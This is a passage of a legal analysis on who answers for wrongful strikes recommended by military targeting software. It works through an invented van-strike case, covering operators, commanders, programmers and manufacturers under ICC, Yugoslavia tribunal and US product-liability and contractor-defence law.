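The Yugoslavia tribunal required a commander to have "reason to know" of the crimes. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, describes that standard as having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Commanders without such information were not liable merely for failing to look for it. The ICC's "should have known" standard is stricter, and the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba read it as requiring commanders to find out what their troops were doing. A lack of error reports would therefore be a weaker defence at the ICC, particularly for a commander who had never asked for any.

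How much a report of errors should alarm a commander depends partly on the error rate officials promised. Suppose the van system's certificate gave a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a shift of 120 recommendations would contain at least one error about 70 per cent of the time, so one reported error would be little reason to doubt the certificate. Six or more errors would occur in only about one shift in 700, so a commander who heard of six in a shift should suspect that the certificate was wrong. Commanders can make this comparison only if someone investigates the deaths.

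Human Rights Watch asks whether an error by one robot would give a commander notice about others of the same model, and whether mistaking a civilian for a fighter would warn the commander of other kinds of failure. The answer to the first question should usually be yes, because two drones running the same software are likely to share its defects, whereas one soldier's misidentification of a van reveals little about the next soldier. The second question is harder, because a record of misidentified vans is good evidence about how the system will handle similar vehicles but weak evidence about how it estimates civilian harm near a tank.

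Spadaro argues that the first malfunction puts both the operator and the commander on notice, even if neither committed a crime. The commander may then have to withdraw the system until engineers correct it. But notice alone does not remove the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. If recklessness is enough for a crime, operators who knowingly keep using the faulty system may commit one, and their commander may be liable for letting them. Both may still escape conviction at the ICC.

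### Three versions of the van case

The following versions differ in what the operator and the commander knew before the strike.

| Version | Operator at the ICC | Operator if recklessness is enough | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors called the system reliable, and nobody had reported errors | No intent or knowledge | No reason to doubt the recommendation | No subordinate's crime to answer for |
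| The operator knew that 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong | Probably no knowledge that this van was civilian | Possible, depending on what the operator saw | Liable only if the operator committed a crime and the other conditions are met |
| The commander knew the error rate, hid it from the operator and ordered a decision within 20 seconds | A strong defence of mistake | Unlikely | No liability under Article 28, but possibly direct liability |

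In the first version, the family's deaths are probably not a war crime. The operator might still have been careless, and some national laws could punish that, but neither the ICC's standard nor the Yugoslavia tribunal's covers ordinary carelessness.

In the second version, the operator knows of a 5 per cent risk of error, which is far from virtual certainty. Knowing a general error rate probably should not be enough to make someone reckless either, because every artillery gunner knows that some shells go astray. The picture on the screen matters more. Suppose 40 per cent of the civilian vehicles that the system wrongly flags have luggage on the roof, compared with 2 per cent of the military ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and 20 of those show luggage, while 950 are right and 19 of those show luggage. A recommended vehicle with luggage on the roof is therefore slightly more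 likely to be civilian than military.

An operator who knew this, saw the luggage and fired anyway would be reckless under the Yugoslavia tribunal's definition. At the ICC, the prosecution would still have to prove that the operator meant to attack civilians. Judges might infer that intent from the decision to fire, but they could equally conclude that the operator hoped the van was military.

In the third version, the commander is the more natural defendant. If operators catch 20 per cent of the errors, 4 per cent of all recommendations lead to a wrongful strike. The chance of at least one such strike in a shift is 1 − 0.96¹²⁰, or about 99 per cent. Boutin notes an argument that commanders who knowingly deploy an unpredictable system may be reckless. The same argument applies to commanders who deploy a predictably wrong system and prevent anyone from checking it.

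Even the ICC's higher standard might cover this commander, because a 99 per cent chance is close to virtual certainty. The international criminal law scholar Héctor Olásolo reads Article 30 as covering defendants who do not want civilians to die but accept their deaths as a necessary consequence of the main aim. Kai Ambos, another scholar, thinks the attack must be aimed at harming civilians. The Katanga judgment favours the defence, since the commander's primary object was to destroy military vehicles. The commander could also point out that each strike was a separate attack with only a 4 per cent chance of being wrongful. A conviction at the ICC is therefore possible but unlikely.

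### How an approval can protect or expose the operator

The certificate helps the operator prove an honest mistake. If lawyers, engineers and senior officers had all accepted the system, an operator could sincerely believe that its recommendations were sound. Defence lawyers could also argue that the operator made a "forced error", a term Bo takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for a human mistake that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable.

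But the approval also records that the operator authorized the strike. If the interface makes the operator tick a box confirming that they have verified the target, and they tick it after a glance, the log contains a false statement with their name and the time. In the original van case, a prosecutor could also ask why an operator who spent only a third of the shift reviewing targets did not look longer. The operator would need evidence that recommendations came in bursts or that they were under pressure to answer quickly, and the army controls that evidence.

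Bo warns that courts may blame operators because they are the people closest to the harm, as has happened to pilots and users of self-driving cars, a pattern called the "moral crumple zone". This danger would grow if countries adopted crimes based on negligence, which require no awareness of the risk. The US Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, defines negligence as a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the defendant's situation. A fair court would therefore ask what a reasonable operator could do in 20 seconds with one image, not what an investigator could find in a week.

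Coco suggests requiring operators to record their full reasons for approving a target or deciding not to stop an attack. The record could protect careful operators and expose careless ones. It would also quickly show when human control is only nominal, because nobody can study a target and write a proper explanation in 20 seconds.

### Military discipline after the Kunduz hospital strike

Armed forces can discipline their members without proving a war crime, and often without a trial. American military law, for example, makes dereliction of duty an offence even if it results from neglect.

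The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 shows how this can work. *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Drake, 2021) describes how an AC-130 gunship took off early to attack a Taliban compound, without a list of protected buildings on board. Its video feed failed, and after enemy fire forced it off course, the target's coordinates led the crew to an empty field. They searched by eye, found a building that resembled the target and sent its coordinates to their superiors. The superiors confirmed them without the required check against their own list of protected buildings, and ground troops confirmed a target that they could not see.

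The building was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and continued for 29 minutes. Staff at Bagram air base learned after 12 minutes that the target was a hospital, but the attack went on for another 17. It killed 42 people and injured 37.

The military investigation found no war crime and attributed the attack to a chain of human errors, equipment failures and procedural mistakes. Sixteen personnel received administrative punishments, ranging from counselling to removal from command, and nobody was prosecuted. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but said that the term "war crime" usually applied only to intentional acts. That reasoning is closer to the ICC's approach than to the Yugoslavia tribunal's. An independent court applying the tribunal's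 standard would at least have had to ask who had recognised the risk and carried on, especially after the warning reached Bagram.

Drake classes the AC-130 as semi-autonomous, but people chose the building in Kunduz, so the case is weak evidence about trust in targeting software. It more closely resembles the van case in that each person relied on someone else's check. The crew expected their superiors to catch a mistake, and the superiors assumed the crew had found the right building. Discipline reached more people than a criminal trial probably would have, including some who had never fired a weapon. But the army investigated and punished its own members, and a reprimand is a small penalty for 42 deaths. In the van case, the army would also have to decide whether to discipline the officials who had certified the system, and they might be senior to the investigators.

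### Whether it is enough that someone decides to deploy

Defenders of existing law argue that a human is always responsible because someone always decides to use the weapon. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes an apparent consensus among delegations in the UN expert group that legal responsibility lies with a human. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in AI.

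Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, adds that the law already leaves some wartime deaths unpunished. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this gap. Bo replies that the gap is not inevitable, and that armies too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets.

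Human Rights Watch, unlike the defenders of existing law, argues that operators and commanders would usually escape criminal liability for the acts of a fully autonomous weapon. Operators would rarely have intended or foreseen the particular attack. Command responsibility would fail because a robot can neither commit a crime nor be punished, and because commanders might not know enough to expect an unlawful attack or might be unable to stop it in time. Until the first errors came to light, a weapon could attack civilians repeatedly and nobody would have a duty to intervene. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty banning such weapons.

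There is always a person to investigate, as the defenders say, but they have not shown that this person will have committed a crime. Deciding to deploy a weapon is lawful in itself, and guilt depends on what the person knew and accepted. Human Rights Watch is right about this obstacle, although it takes less account of commanders who know the weapon's error rate. These commanders can foresee wrongful strikes and prevent them by not using the weapon.

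Heller's comparison depends on which soldiers the machine replaces. If they would have made honest mistakes, the gap stays the same for each wrongful strike, but it grows if the machine lets an army carry out many more such strikes. If they would have murdered civilians, there are fewer crimes to punish.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not help the family in the van, because an operator approved that strike. An army could comply with the ban by adding an approval button, and the operator and commander would keep the same legal defences.

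## The liability of programmers

If the van operator made an honest mistake and the commander had no guilty subordinate to answer for, prosecutors may turn to the people who trained the software to recognize military vehicles. In *Scapegoats!*, Seixas Nunes argues that designers and programmers should be considered potentially liable for war crimes. The main reason to look at them, which the legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack gave in 2014, is that control over what a weapon does shifts from its operator to its developers as it becomes more autonomous.

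Influence over a weapon is not a crime, however. The prosecution must prove that a programmer did something the law forbids, that it led to the attack, and that the programmer had the required state of mind.

### From the code to the attack

*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) examines whether a programmer can carry out the act that a war crime requires. The most likely charge is an indiscriminate attack, one that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. The Rome Statute does not list this as a separate crime, so courts treat it as a form of attacking civilians.

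Under the statute, the crime is complete once someone directs the attack, even if every civilian survives, whereas Additional Protocol I also requires the attack to cause death or serious injury. This difference matters less for a programmer than for a gunner, because the programmer's work comes long before both the attack and the deaths. Under either treaty, the prosecution has to connect the programmer to a strike that may happen years later.

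The simplest test of causation is whether the family would have died "but for" the programmer's act. But whoever made the drone's battery also meets this test, so legal systems narrow it. For reckless and negligent crimes, the US Model Penal Code broadly requires that the harm was within the risk that the person knew of or should have known of. Some German theories require that the person created or increased an unlawful risk. International criminal law has a less developed account of causation, and Bo suggests borrowing from these ideas. Programmers would then be liable only for risks that they could foresee and that their own job required them to prevent.

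Under this approach, a programmer may be responsible for a badly designed algorithm that confuses vans with troop carriers, but not for a failed radio link. If an enemy feeds the weapon false data or disguises a target, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have foreseen that kind of interference and protected the weapon against it.

### What a programmer can foresee

Foreseeability is harder to establish when software learns from raw data. A programmer may not know which features the system has learned, and the battlefield may change unexpectedly. Bo assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of such data and learning methods to owe a duty of care over them, but accepts that this could change.

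That assumption is too generous to a programmer who has seen the software misread three vans in ten in tests, even if, as Justice in Conflict points out, developers often cannot fully explain a particular output.

Programmers' liability also depends on where the weapon is used. If programmers train the van system on desert convoys and tell the army so, but the army uses it in a snowy town, the army is mainly responsible for the resulting errors. If the army then reports 300 misidentified vans and the programmers release the next version unchanged, they can no longer call the errors unforeseeable. Weapons programmers may also be closer to the fighting than car programmers, since an army may need them to update software or change target settings during an operation.

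### The routes to a conviction

**Direct perpetration** means committing the crime oneself, with the weapon as a tool. *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) gives the hypothetical case of a rogue developer who alters the code so that a weapon identifies civilians as combatants. Winter thinks this unlikely, because developers have little to gain from it and their colleagues would probably notice. Direct perpetration is clearest when the programmer also launches the attack. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) gives the example of someone who intentionally uses a destructive computer worm that spreads indiscriminately. A weapons programmer, however, normally hands the product to an army, which decides when to use it.

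**Indirect perpetration** means committing a crime through another person, who may be innocent. For example, a doctor who kills a patient by having an unsuspecting nurse inject poison is guilty of murder. Similarly, a programmer could hide a rule that marks families' vans as military and rely on the operator to approve the strikes in good faith. This form of liability fits cases where the operator's control is only nominal, but the programmer must personally have the intent and knowledge that the crime requires.

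**Joint perpetration** at the ICC requires a common plan and an essential contribution from each participant. A programmer and an officer would have such a plan if they agreed to mark every minibus in a district as a target. Engineers who set out to build an accurate weapon would not have one, even if some strikes go wrong.

The Yugoslavia tribunal went further with an extended form of "joint criminal enterprise". Under it, a member of a criminal group could be guilty of crimes outside the group's plan if those crimes were foreseeable and the member willingly took that risk. Winter argues that this could make developers accountable in certain contexts. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, reply that the Rome Statute does not mention the extended form, that the ICC has never applied it and that the special court in Cambodia rejected it. The extended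 form would also fail against most weapons companies because their staff share no criminal purpose.

**Aiding and abetting** means helping someone else commit a crime. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and in a 2016 judgment on witness bribery the ICC's judges confirmed that knowledge alone is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the help had a substantial effect and that the helper knew it would assist the crime. If a militia tells a programmer that it will use the software to hunt civilians, and the programmer disapproves but wants the fee, the programmer is guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. At the ICC, the defence could argue that the programmer's purpose was to earn money.

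Winter doubts that even the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach would cover developers, because its 1999 judgment in the Tadić case described aiding as acts "specifically directed" at a particular crime. But in 2014 the tribunal's appeal judges held in the Šainović case that specific direction is not a requirement, which weakens Winter's objection.

McFarland compares developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used in their death camps. In 1946 a British military court sentenced the owner of one supplier and his deputy to death because they knew how the SS was using the gas. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the deliveries. A junior programmer could make a similar argument.

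The greatest obstacle to convicting a programmer of aiding is that somebody else must have committed a crime. If the operator and the commander both made honest mistakes, there is no crime to aid under either standard.

Scharf and Bazzy propose to avoid this by treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's conviction of Germain Katanga, who helped arm a militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him under a provision on contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. But the militia meant to attack civilians, and Katanga knew it. Software has no intentions that a programmer could know about, and an army that mistakes a van for a military vehicle has no common purpose of killing civilians. Scharf and Bazzy would also hold liable people who merely "should have known", whereas this provision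 requires at least knowledge of the group's intention. Their proposal therefore requires changing the law, although they present it as adapting existing principles.

### Work finished before the war

McFarland and McCormack also noted that programmers usually finish their work before any conflict exists, whereas a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. According to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor, the conflict must have played a substantial part in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit the crime, its purpose or the way it was committed. The perpetrator must also have been aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. If the van system's programmers finished in 2023 and the war began in 2026, no such facts existed when they did their work.

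Bo offers two replies. The first is that a programmer's control starts with the programming and continues until its effects appear in battle. This is hard to accept for a programmer who has left the company and can no longer change the code. The second is that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict. This is more convincing, because a programmer who sends an army a new version during a war knows about the war and is working for one side in it.

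Timing is less of a problem for aiding and abetting. The operator's or commander's crime provides the link to the conflict, and the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that a helper's contribution could come before the crime. But a programmer will rarely know about a particular crime in a war that has not started.

In the final policy on cyber-enabled crimes, issued in December 2025, the ICC prosecutor at least shows an interest in people who supply the means. GMA News quotes the office as prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the policy also recognises the need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility.

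### Four programmers

The following four people are invented. All of them worked on the van system during the war, so timing is not an obstacle.

| Programmer | At the ICC | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Builds in an unlawful target rule | Guilty if they knew it would mark civilians | Guilty |
| Knows of a dangerous error and stays silent | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Designs an approval screen that hides evidence | Guilty only if they meant operators to attack civilians | Possibly guilty, depending on what they knew |
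| Mislabels data in a team of hundreds | Not guilty | Not guilty |

#### The unlawful rule

In the strongest of the four cases, the programmer adds a rule that marks every van leaving a certain district as military, knowing that families are fleeing from there. The operator sees only the label and approves the strike, which makes the programmer an indirect perpetrator.

The army's certificate does not help this programmer. If the reviewers never saw the rule, they approved a different product from the one the army used. If officials asked for the rule, they may be joint perpetrators, and their signatures are evidence of the plan. A programmer who sincerely believed that only enemy soldiers were using those vans would have a defence of mistake, as an operator would.

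#### The silent programmer

A programmer finds in a test that 60 of the 200 vans the software recommended as targets were civilian, an error rate of 30 per cent. The programmer still releases the software, with a manual that gives an error rate of 5 per cent for all vehicles and leaves out the test.

If the army attacks ten vans on the system's recommendation, the chance that all ten are military is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The programmer can therefore be nearly certain that civilians will die unless the operators catch the errors. But the ICC would still ask whether the programmer meant civilians to be the object of the attacks, and this programmer probably only wanted to meet a deadline. Where recklessness is enough, the case against the programmer is much stronger than the case against the operator, because the programmer had weeks to think about the system's error rate.

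The programmer has a stronger defence if the error was discovered only after delivery. The programmer is then accused of failing to warn, which Bo explains is criminal only if the programmer had a legal duty to prevent the harm. The court would also have to decide whether a warning would have stopped the strike. If the programmer told a manager who suppressed the report, the manager is the more natural defendant.

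#### The approval screen

The drone's second camera has filmed children climbing into the van, but the screen shows the operator only a label and one cropped picture. Suppose operators catch 90 per cent of errors with both pictures and 20 per cent with one. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, they would approve ten with both pictures and 80 with one. If operators who catch an error with one picture would also catch it with both, the screen's design accounts for 70 of those 80 strikes.

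The full screen would thus have had an 87.5 per cent chance of preventing any one strike. A criminal court might not accept that as proof beyond reasonable doubt under the "but for" test, though the design would easily meet a test of increased risk.

Bo suggests that interfaces arguably fall outside programmers' obligations. This is reasonable for someone who wrote only the code that recognises vehicles. But if people answer for the risks within their own job, an interface designer should answer for a misleading screen.

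The designer's criminal liability then depends on their state of mind. Someone who removed the second picture to make the screen easier to read made a bad design choice but did not commit a war crime. Someone who had seen the 20 per cent figure and kept the screen because the army wanted faster approvals was arguably reckless. Only a designer who wanted operators to attack civilians would clearly meet the ICC's standard.

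#### The data labeller

Suppose 400 people label two million training images, 5,000 each, and one tired labeller marks 50 civilian vans as military. The weapon later strikes a family's van that its software has mistaken for a military vehicle. The software would almost certainly have made the same mistake without those 50 images, so the labeller did not cause the strike and could not have foreseen it.

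Bo, who uses "programmer" more narrowly to mean people who write code, says that labelling errors might be attributable to someone, but not to the programmers. In this case, that could be a supervisor who told all 400 labellers to mark doubtful vehicles as military. That instruction could have changed the software's behaviour in a way that one labeller's mistakes could not. A conviction would still require proof of what the supervisor knew or intended.

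### Whether human approval breaks the causal chain

A programmer's lawyer will argue that the operator's approval was a new decision that broke the causal link between the code and the deaths. In many legal systems, a free and informed choice by another person can have that effect. But under one theory that Bo describes, it matters whether the accused helped to bring about the intervening event. An operator who approves a strike after 20 seconds because the software labelled the van as military is acting on information that the programmers' work produced, so that approval should not break the causal link.

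The result is different if the operator saw the children on live video and fired anyway. The programmer did not cause that choice in the relevant sense, though a programmer who knowingly helped the operator attack civilians could still be guilty of aiding.

Nominal control therefore makes it easier to treat the programmer as a perpetrator, because it preserves the causal chain. It also makes it harder to treat the programmer as an accomplice, because it tends to make the operator innocent, which leaves no crime for the programmer to have aided. A programmer who relies on the "human in the loop" certificate has to persuade the court that the operator had real control, and the prosecution could respond with a test showing that operators missed most of the errors.

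### The Uber death of 2018

In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

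The US National Transportation Safety Board faulted both the driver and Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crosswalk. Uber had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Bo regards the case as typical of the tendency to blame users, but Vasquez had more control than the van operator, since she would have seen the danger if she had been looking at the road.

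The law also differs because, as Bo notes, negligence is not enough for a war crime. A programmer who carelessly forgot that pedestrians cross in the middle of a road could face a homicide charge in many countries, but one who carelessly forgot that families drive vans through war zones would not be guilty of a war crime.

Mistakes are also easier to discover on the road than in war, because a car should never hit a pedestrian, whereas a wrongful strike can look like a successful one. The safety board could examine Uber's data and publish its findings, but after a strike the army usually holds the data and may keep them secret.

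According to the Asser Institute, Bo regards criminal law as a last resort and thinks civil claims, product liability or state responsibility will often be more suitable. If a programmer was merely careless, this usually means a claim against the company that sold the system.

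## The liability of manufacturers

Someone who sues a manufacturer for compensation does not have to prove that anybody intended to attack civilians, or that the operator or commander committed a crime, so this looks like the easiest route for the family in the van. In the United States, however, several rules protect companies that supply the armed forces, and two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 changed what victims can claim.

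### What makes a product defective

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a camera fitted at the wrong angle on one drone. The manufacturer is liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was. Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same unless an installation goes wrong.

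A design defect affects every unit. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A company can also be liable for failing to warn, for example if its manual leaves out a test that found a 30 per cent error rate for vans.

The family's complaint would be that the system led the army to aim at them, since a weapon is not defective merely for destroying what its user aims at. They never bought or used the system, but American courts generally let bystanders sue. The courts have not settled whether software alone is a product, although software inside a drone is easier to treat as part of a product.

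### Whether an approval screen can be a design defect

At the catch rates assumed earlier, operators would approve 4.8 wrongful strikes per shift with the one-picture screen, and 0.6 if it also showed the second camera's picture. If the extra picture adds ten seconds to each review, total review time rises from 40 minutes to an hour, which still fits into a two-hour shift. Since the second picture would prevent about four wrongful strikes per shift and operators would have time to review it, there is a good argument that the one-picture screen is defective.

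The manufacturer's best defense is that the army made operators work too fast. If the manual limited an operator to 20 recommendations an hour and the army sent 60, the manufacturer could blame the army's misuse. But manufacturers have to design for misuse they can foresee, and one that advertised 60 targets an hour could hardly claim that it didn't foresee that pace.

A later improvement can help a victim show that a better design was possible. After the Minab school strike, according to one unnamed source, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. American evidence rules do not let a claimant use such a change to prove that the earlier product was defective, but a claimant can use it to prove that a better design was possible if the company denies this.

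### When the government chose the design

The US Supreme Court created the government contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case Justice Clarence Thomas revisited in the Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In *Boyle*, a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a training crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract required that design, so the company could not have obeyed both the contract and the state law on which the father relied. People cannot sue the government over its discretionary design choices, and the justices did not want them to challenge the same choices by suing the supplier.

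The defence overrides a claim under state law if:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Without the duty to warn, a company would gain by keeping quiet about a danger that might cost it the contract.

The government contractor defence generally does not cover a stock model that the government buys as is, or a feature that the specifications do not address. In an example from *Boyle*, the government specifies how much an air conditioner must cool but not how to build it, so the manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still fulfil the contract.

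Within those limits, the defence has protected manufacturers well. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2012) describes a ruling in favour of Boeing and other companies after bad weather shut down the engines of an Army helicopter in Afghanistan. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* reports the same result in a case about an Osprey aircraft whose engine failed after taking in sand. A supplier also need not warn the government about a hazard the government already knows about. Goldberg Segalla's *Summary Judgment Affirmed for Two Defendants* summarises an asbestos case that Lockheed won partly because the government had known of the hazard well before the claimant was exposed to it.

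### The *Boyle* test and the van

If the US Army owned the van system and the family sued its maker, the result would depend on who chose the feature the family blames and who knew what about it.

| Facts | Does the defence succeed? |
|---|---|
| Army officers compared two screens and ordered the one-picture version, knowing that operators missed more errors with it | Probably |
| The contract required an approval step and 95 per cent accuracy, and the company designed the screen itself | Probably not, because the specifications were silent on the screen |
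| The Army approved the screen and the software, but the company hid its test on vans | No |
| The Army approved both, and nobody had tested the system on vans | Possibly, because the company knew of no danger to disclose |
| The company delivered an older version of the software than the one the Army had approved | No, because the product did not conform |

Trained software makes it harder to show that the government approved precise specifications. An officer can read a drawing of a hatch, but nobody in the Army can specify which image features the software will treat as signs of a military vehicle. The contract is more likely to set a result, such as 95 per cent accuracy, and leave the method to the company, as with the air conditioner. The company could answer that the Army tested and approved one frozen version. This is a fair answer only if officials saw how that version failed, and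 not just its average accuracy.

The defence is weakest where the company hid a danger, and a system can meet its specification and still be seriously dangerous. Suppose 12 of the 120 recommendations in a shift are vans. At an error rate of 30 per cent, 3.6 of them are wrong. If 2.4 of the other 108 recommendations are also wrong, the total is six, or the 5 per cent that the contract allows. The product conforms, but the overall rate does not reveal the high error rate for vans, where mistakes are most likely to kill a family. A company that knew the figure for vans and did not pass it on loses the defence, even if the Army certified the system.

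A company that never tested its software on vans is in a better position, because it can disclose only what it knows. The rule gives companies less reason to conceal bad results, but it also discourages them from testing. The Army can correct this by requiring the test in the contract, so that a company that skips it is in breach.

Even if the manufacturer lost the defence, the family would still have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect led to the strike.

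### Whether passing a review helps the company

A weapons review concerns lawful use, so passing one is not the same as government approval of the weapon's design. Under *Boyle*, the company has to show that officials approved the particular feature that the family blames. A certificate with the words "human in the loop" proves that officials wanted an approval step, but it is weak evidence that they chose a screen with one cropped picture.

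A government official's signature on a design may not be enough to protect the manufacturer. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about Navy divers who drowned in a submarine's diving chamber, a federal appeals court held that officials must evaluate a design, not just rubber-stamp it, for the government to have approved it. If the reviewers of the van system had only glanced at the screen drawings before signing them, much as the operator approved the strike, the company could not rely on their signatures.

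The review's records may matter more than its result. If they show that the company gave officials the results of the test on vans and that the officials accepted the risk, the company has good evidence that it disclosed the danger. Records showing that officials asked for results by vehicle type and received only an average would instead help the family. Approval covers only the version that officials saw, so a later update could leave the company without the defence.

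### Claims that arise from combat

*Boyle* concerned a training accident. For deaths in combat, companies have relied on another protection, an exception in the law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence. The exception excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. It does not mention contractors, but some courts extended it to them.

The leading example is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a lawsuit over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. Relatives of the dead accused the crew of negligence and the makers of the Aegis combat system of design defects, and argued that both had contributed to the misidentification of the airliner. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all their claims.

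The court gave three main reasons for the exception. Congress did not want soldiers to worry about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions, it made little sense to compensate only a few of the many innocent victims of war, and few Americans would want to punish their own forces for acts of self-preservation. The court extended this protection to manufacturers, reasoning that the armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack and that allowing suits against manufacturers would indirectly create one.

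These reasons apply better to a captain with less than four minutes to decide than to a company with years to design a display. Engineers in an office do not need to be bold, and the prospect of paying damages might make them more careful. The argument about compensation is stronger, since a family killed because of a faulty screen has suffered no worse than one killed by a stray shell. But courts compensate people for many kinds of wrong without compensating every victim of misfortune.

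Because the case was dismissed, no court ever decided whether the Aegis displays were defective in making it hard to see that the airliner was climbing.

#### What *Hencely* changed

*Hencely* began with a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, had let him borrow tools he used to make the bomb, and had not escorted him out after his shift. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him and suffered permanent brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

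The lower courts dismissed Hencely's claim against Fluor, holding that federal law bars such claims when a contractor is integrated into combatant activities under military command, even if it disobeyed its instructions. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that any federal interest in protecting battlefield decisions could override state law only where the challenged conduct was fairly the military's own. Fluor's alleged failures were contrary to the Army's instructions. The ruling allows Hencely's case to continue but does not make Fluor liable.

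Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, feared that juries would end up judging the military. Fluor had said it would blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member work on the base, so commanders might have to defend wartime policy under cross-examination.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), claimants may now proceed by showing that what the contractor did differed from what the government wanted. In the van case, this would be true if the Army had ordered a screen with both pictures and the company had supplied one with a single picture.

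The case is harder if the Army gave no instruction about the screen. *Hencely* did not overrule *Koohi*, and a manufacturer could point to real differences between them. The enemy injured Hencely, an American soldier, whereas the US Navy killed the people on the airliner in *Koohi*. The manufacturer could also point out that the Army decided to attack the van.

Even so, blanket immunity for weapons makers now looks hard to defend. The family would be challenging the company's choice of screen, and requiring the company to show the operator a second picture would not control when the Army shoots. If the Army chose the screen, *Boyle* already protects the company. The family's case is weakest on the point that worried Alito, because the company would blame the Army's workload and the jury would have to decide whether 20 seconds was reasonable. No court has yet applied *Hencely* to a weapon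 that struck the wrong target.

### The barriers for foreign victims

Foreign victims used to have another route, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which allows foreigners to sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib used it in 2008 to sue CACI, a company that provided interrogators there. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* describes how five appeals reduced the plaintiffs' 20 claims to two. In 2024 a jury awarded each of three men $14 million for conspiracy to commit torture and other cruel treatment. An appeals court upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026.

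The Supreme Court then ended the power of courts to create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. On 28 August 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* and ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case. Claims may survive for three offences known in the eighteenth century (piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors), but a wrongful drone strike is not among them.

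The dismissal did not depend on whether CACI's people had done what the jury found, or on the contractor defence. It was "without prejudice", so it does not itself prevent a new claim on another basis, although time limits might. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the men, says that *Cisco* "gutted" the statute. Accounts that cite the $42 million verdict as proof that foreign victims can win against military contractors are now out of date.

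The van family would have to rely on ordinary tort law, probably in the state where the company has its headquarters. *Hencely* helps them there, but the judge might apply the law of the country where the strike took place, or decide that that country's courts should hear the case. Justice Alito thought that determining what Afghan law required would be daunting. The majority replied that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law.

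Some judges might refuse to hear the case. In *Nejad v. United States* (1989), another lawsuit over the Vincennes, relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 contractors in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The judge regarded the Navy's conduct as a political question for the president and the armed forces. The judges in *Koohi* disagreed on that point and thought courts were capable of deciding claims for damages, even from enemy civilians.

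Secrecy may be the worst obstacle. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold military information from a trial. A company cannot invoke the privilege itself, but it can benefit when the government does. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, the estate of one sailor sued the makers of the ship's defences, including the Phalanx gun. The courts dismissed the case because nobody could try it without classified information. The family of a foreigner killed in a strike will find it harder to sue than the American sailor's estate did, and may not even know that software recommended the strike.

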